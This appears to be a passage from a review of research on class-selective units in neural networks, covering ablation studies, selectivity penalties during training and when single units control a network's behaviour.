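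Their paper also explains how a unit can be essential without being selective. Suppose a network has two classes and two units, each either on or off. An image belongs to class A if exactly one unit is on, and to class B if both are on or both are off. If each unit is on half the time in both classes, its selectivity index is 0 and it carries no information about the class by itself, but the two units together determine the class completely. If either one is removed, the network's accuracy falls to chance. Early layers may contain many such combinations, since their features become informative about the class only when later layers combine them.

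Melander and colleagues found another difference between early and late units in ResNet-50 by measuring how much a channel's activity at each position in the image raised or lowered the score of the network's answer. In early layers, channels that raised the score strongly at some positions also tended to lower it strongly at others. In later layers, the two effects became increasingly independent. Because early channels tend to push the score in both directions, their average response to a class is a poor guide to their effect.

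Depth seems the best explanation for the negative correlation on CIFAR-10, since most of it came from the early layers even when Morcos and colleagues analyzed each layer separately. In the later layers, where they found no relation, redundancy is more plausible. Measuring the class drops in each layer of that network, for both single units and groups of units, would be a good test of both explanations.

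The positive relation that Amjad and colleagues found within layers also calls for caution, because inactive units could produce it. In the third hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of 250 units seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. An inactive unit has a selectivity of 0 and does no damage when ablated, so a layer with many such units will show a positive relation even if selectivity does not predict which active units matter most.

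### Selective units during training

The importance of selective units also changes during training. Ranadive and colleagues found that removing them from ResNet-50 did more harm early on than later. They measured every channel's selectivity after each of 90 epochs, using 50,000 validation photographs, and repeated their ablations at several points in training, one main block of the network at a time. Because accuracy rises during training, they rescaled each accuracy curve to start at 100 and compared epochs by the area under it. A smaller area means the network was more sensitive to the removals.

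Selectivity peaked within the first 2,000 batches of images, about a fifth of the first epoch. It then settled at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the first two modules and 0.4 in the third, but stayed at about 0.7 in the last.

Throughout training, not only at the end, removing selective channels first in the last module lowered overall accuracy more than removing channels at random. Overall accuracy barely reflects damage to a single class, but the effects add up when many channels are removed. The last module has 2,048 channels per layer. If a researcher removed 200 channels from one layer, and each removal lowered accuracy on a different one of the 1,000 classes by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by 200 × 50 / 1,000 = 10 points. Removing just one of them would lower it by 0.05 points. Selective units can therefore be important to overall accuracy as a group even if each one seems negligible.

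Ranadive and colleagues also found that the activity of early and late modules was much more similar in the first few epochs than later in training. They suggest that the network is close to linear during those first epochs, which would let the last layers use class-selective signals from early layers almost directly. The similarity measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

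Selective sets may start to matter before the last module if the damage is measured on the class the units were chosen for. Melander and colleagues chose channels by their contribution to a class and found that removing them became sharply more effective between blocks 6 and 7 of the same kind of 16-block network. They suggest that the way the network represents meaning may change at that depth.

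### Using selective units and needing them

Ablation can show that a trained network uses its selective units, but not that it needed to develop them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tests the second point by discouraging selectivity during training. Leavitt and Morcos subtracted α times the mean selectivity of the units from the usual loss, so that a negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. A ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57% without the penalty. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

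The selectivity could in principle have moved from single units to combinations of units, which the penalty would not cover. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed about the same. Selectivity for classes seems harder to avoid near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

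These results don't conflict with the 23-point drop on "youth hostel". In the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues trained, later layers had learned to rely on the bed unit, so removing it reduced accuracy. A network that never had such a unit would have learned to recognize hostels in another way. Zhou and colleagues' experiment with dropout is consistent with this, since dropout made classes much less dependent on single conv5 units with little loss of accuracy.

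Leavitt and Morcos averaged accuracy over classes, so their results could hide losses on a few classes. A network with low mean selectivity can also have a few highly selective units, although the most heavily penalized networks could not have many. In the ResNet20 with selectivity reduced by a factor of 20, the mean was about 0.01, so at most about 2% of the units in a typical layer could have a selectivity index above 0.5.

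Ranadive and colleagues used the same penalty to test whether the early peak in selectivity matters. They applied it to the first three modules of ResNet-50, with α at −20, in five training runs per condition. Accuracy was significantly worse when the penalty started before training, but almost as good as without it when the penalty started after five epochs. Starting after one epoch did about as little harm, so the first epoch seems to be the sensitive period. A penalty of −1 made little difference even when applied from the start, which fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate a mild penalty.

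They conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training, which may be too strong. When they switched the penalty off after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20, so it could evidently learn well without the early peak, but more slowly. A large penalty at the start also competes with the classification loss before the network has learned anything, which could slow training whether or not selective units are useful. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs also did harm.

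In a position paper, Leavitt and Morcos suggest that single-unit selectivity may be a "red herring" for understanding networks. They warn against assuming that a unit is responsible for a well-defined part of a network's behaviour, or that its behaviour is representative of the whole network. They recommend studying information spread across many units instead. They cite Donnelly and Roegiest as showing that ablating the sentiment unit hardly matters, but that study never removed the unit from the running language model, so this part of their evidence is weaker than they imply.

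Zhou and colleagues had already answered the 2018 version of this argument by saying that both sets of results are compatible. Their reply is convincing for trained networks, but it doesn't show that selective units explain why a network performs well, and the penalty experiments suggest that often they do not. Examining a particular classifier's bed unit can help explain why it confuses hostels with hospitals, but it may reveal little about what makes classifiers accurate.

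### When to expect a selective unit to have control

A selective unit is more likely to control a behaviour if the layers that produce the behaviour receive its output directly. In ResNet-18, the classifier takes as input the average activation of each channel in the last block, and UnAct could remove a class by weakening the channels most active for it. In a vision transformer, each neuron adds to a running sum that later parts of the network process further. Choosing neurons by activation left the class almost intact, and choosing them by their estimated contribution to the class's score worked much better, though still less well than in ResNet-18.

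The unit should also have few substitutes on the input in question. Lakretz and colleagues' singular unit became crucial only when an attractor made other units indicate a plural verb. Training affects the number of substitutes. Morcos and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with dropout, which randomly switched off 10%, 20% or 30% of the units. After training, the networks lost little accuracy until the share of units ablated exceeded the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy quickly, as expected if they had learned just enough copies to survive the dropout.

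The behaviour has to match what the unit responds to, which may not be a class. The trade-sign unit, for example, mattered for both the ambulance and pop bottle classes.

Insertion and steering also require the rest of the network to be in a suitable state. The door units produced doors on buildings but almost never in the sky. The size of the change matters too. Arora and colleagues' state-capital neuron changed answers at activations close to its usual ones, while the neurons in Liu's experiments needed a much larger change, and too large a change made the text break down.
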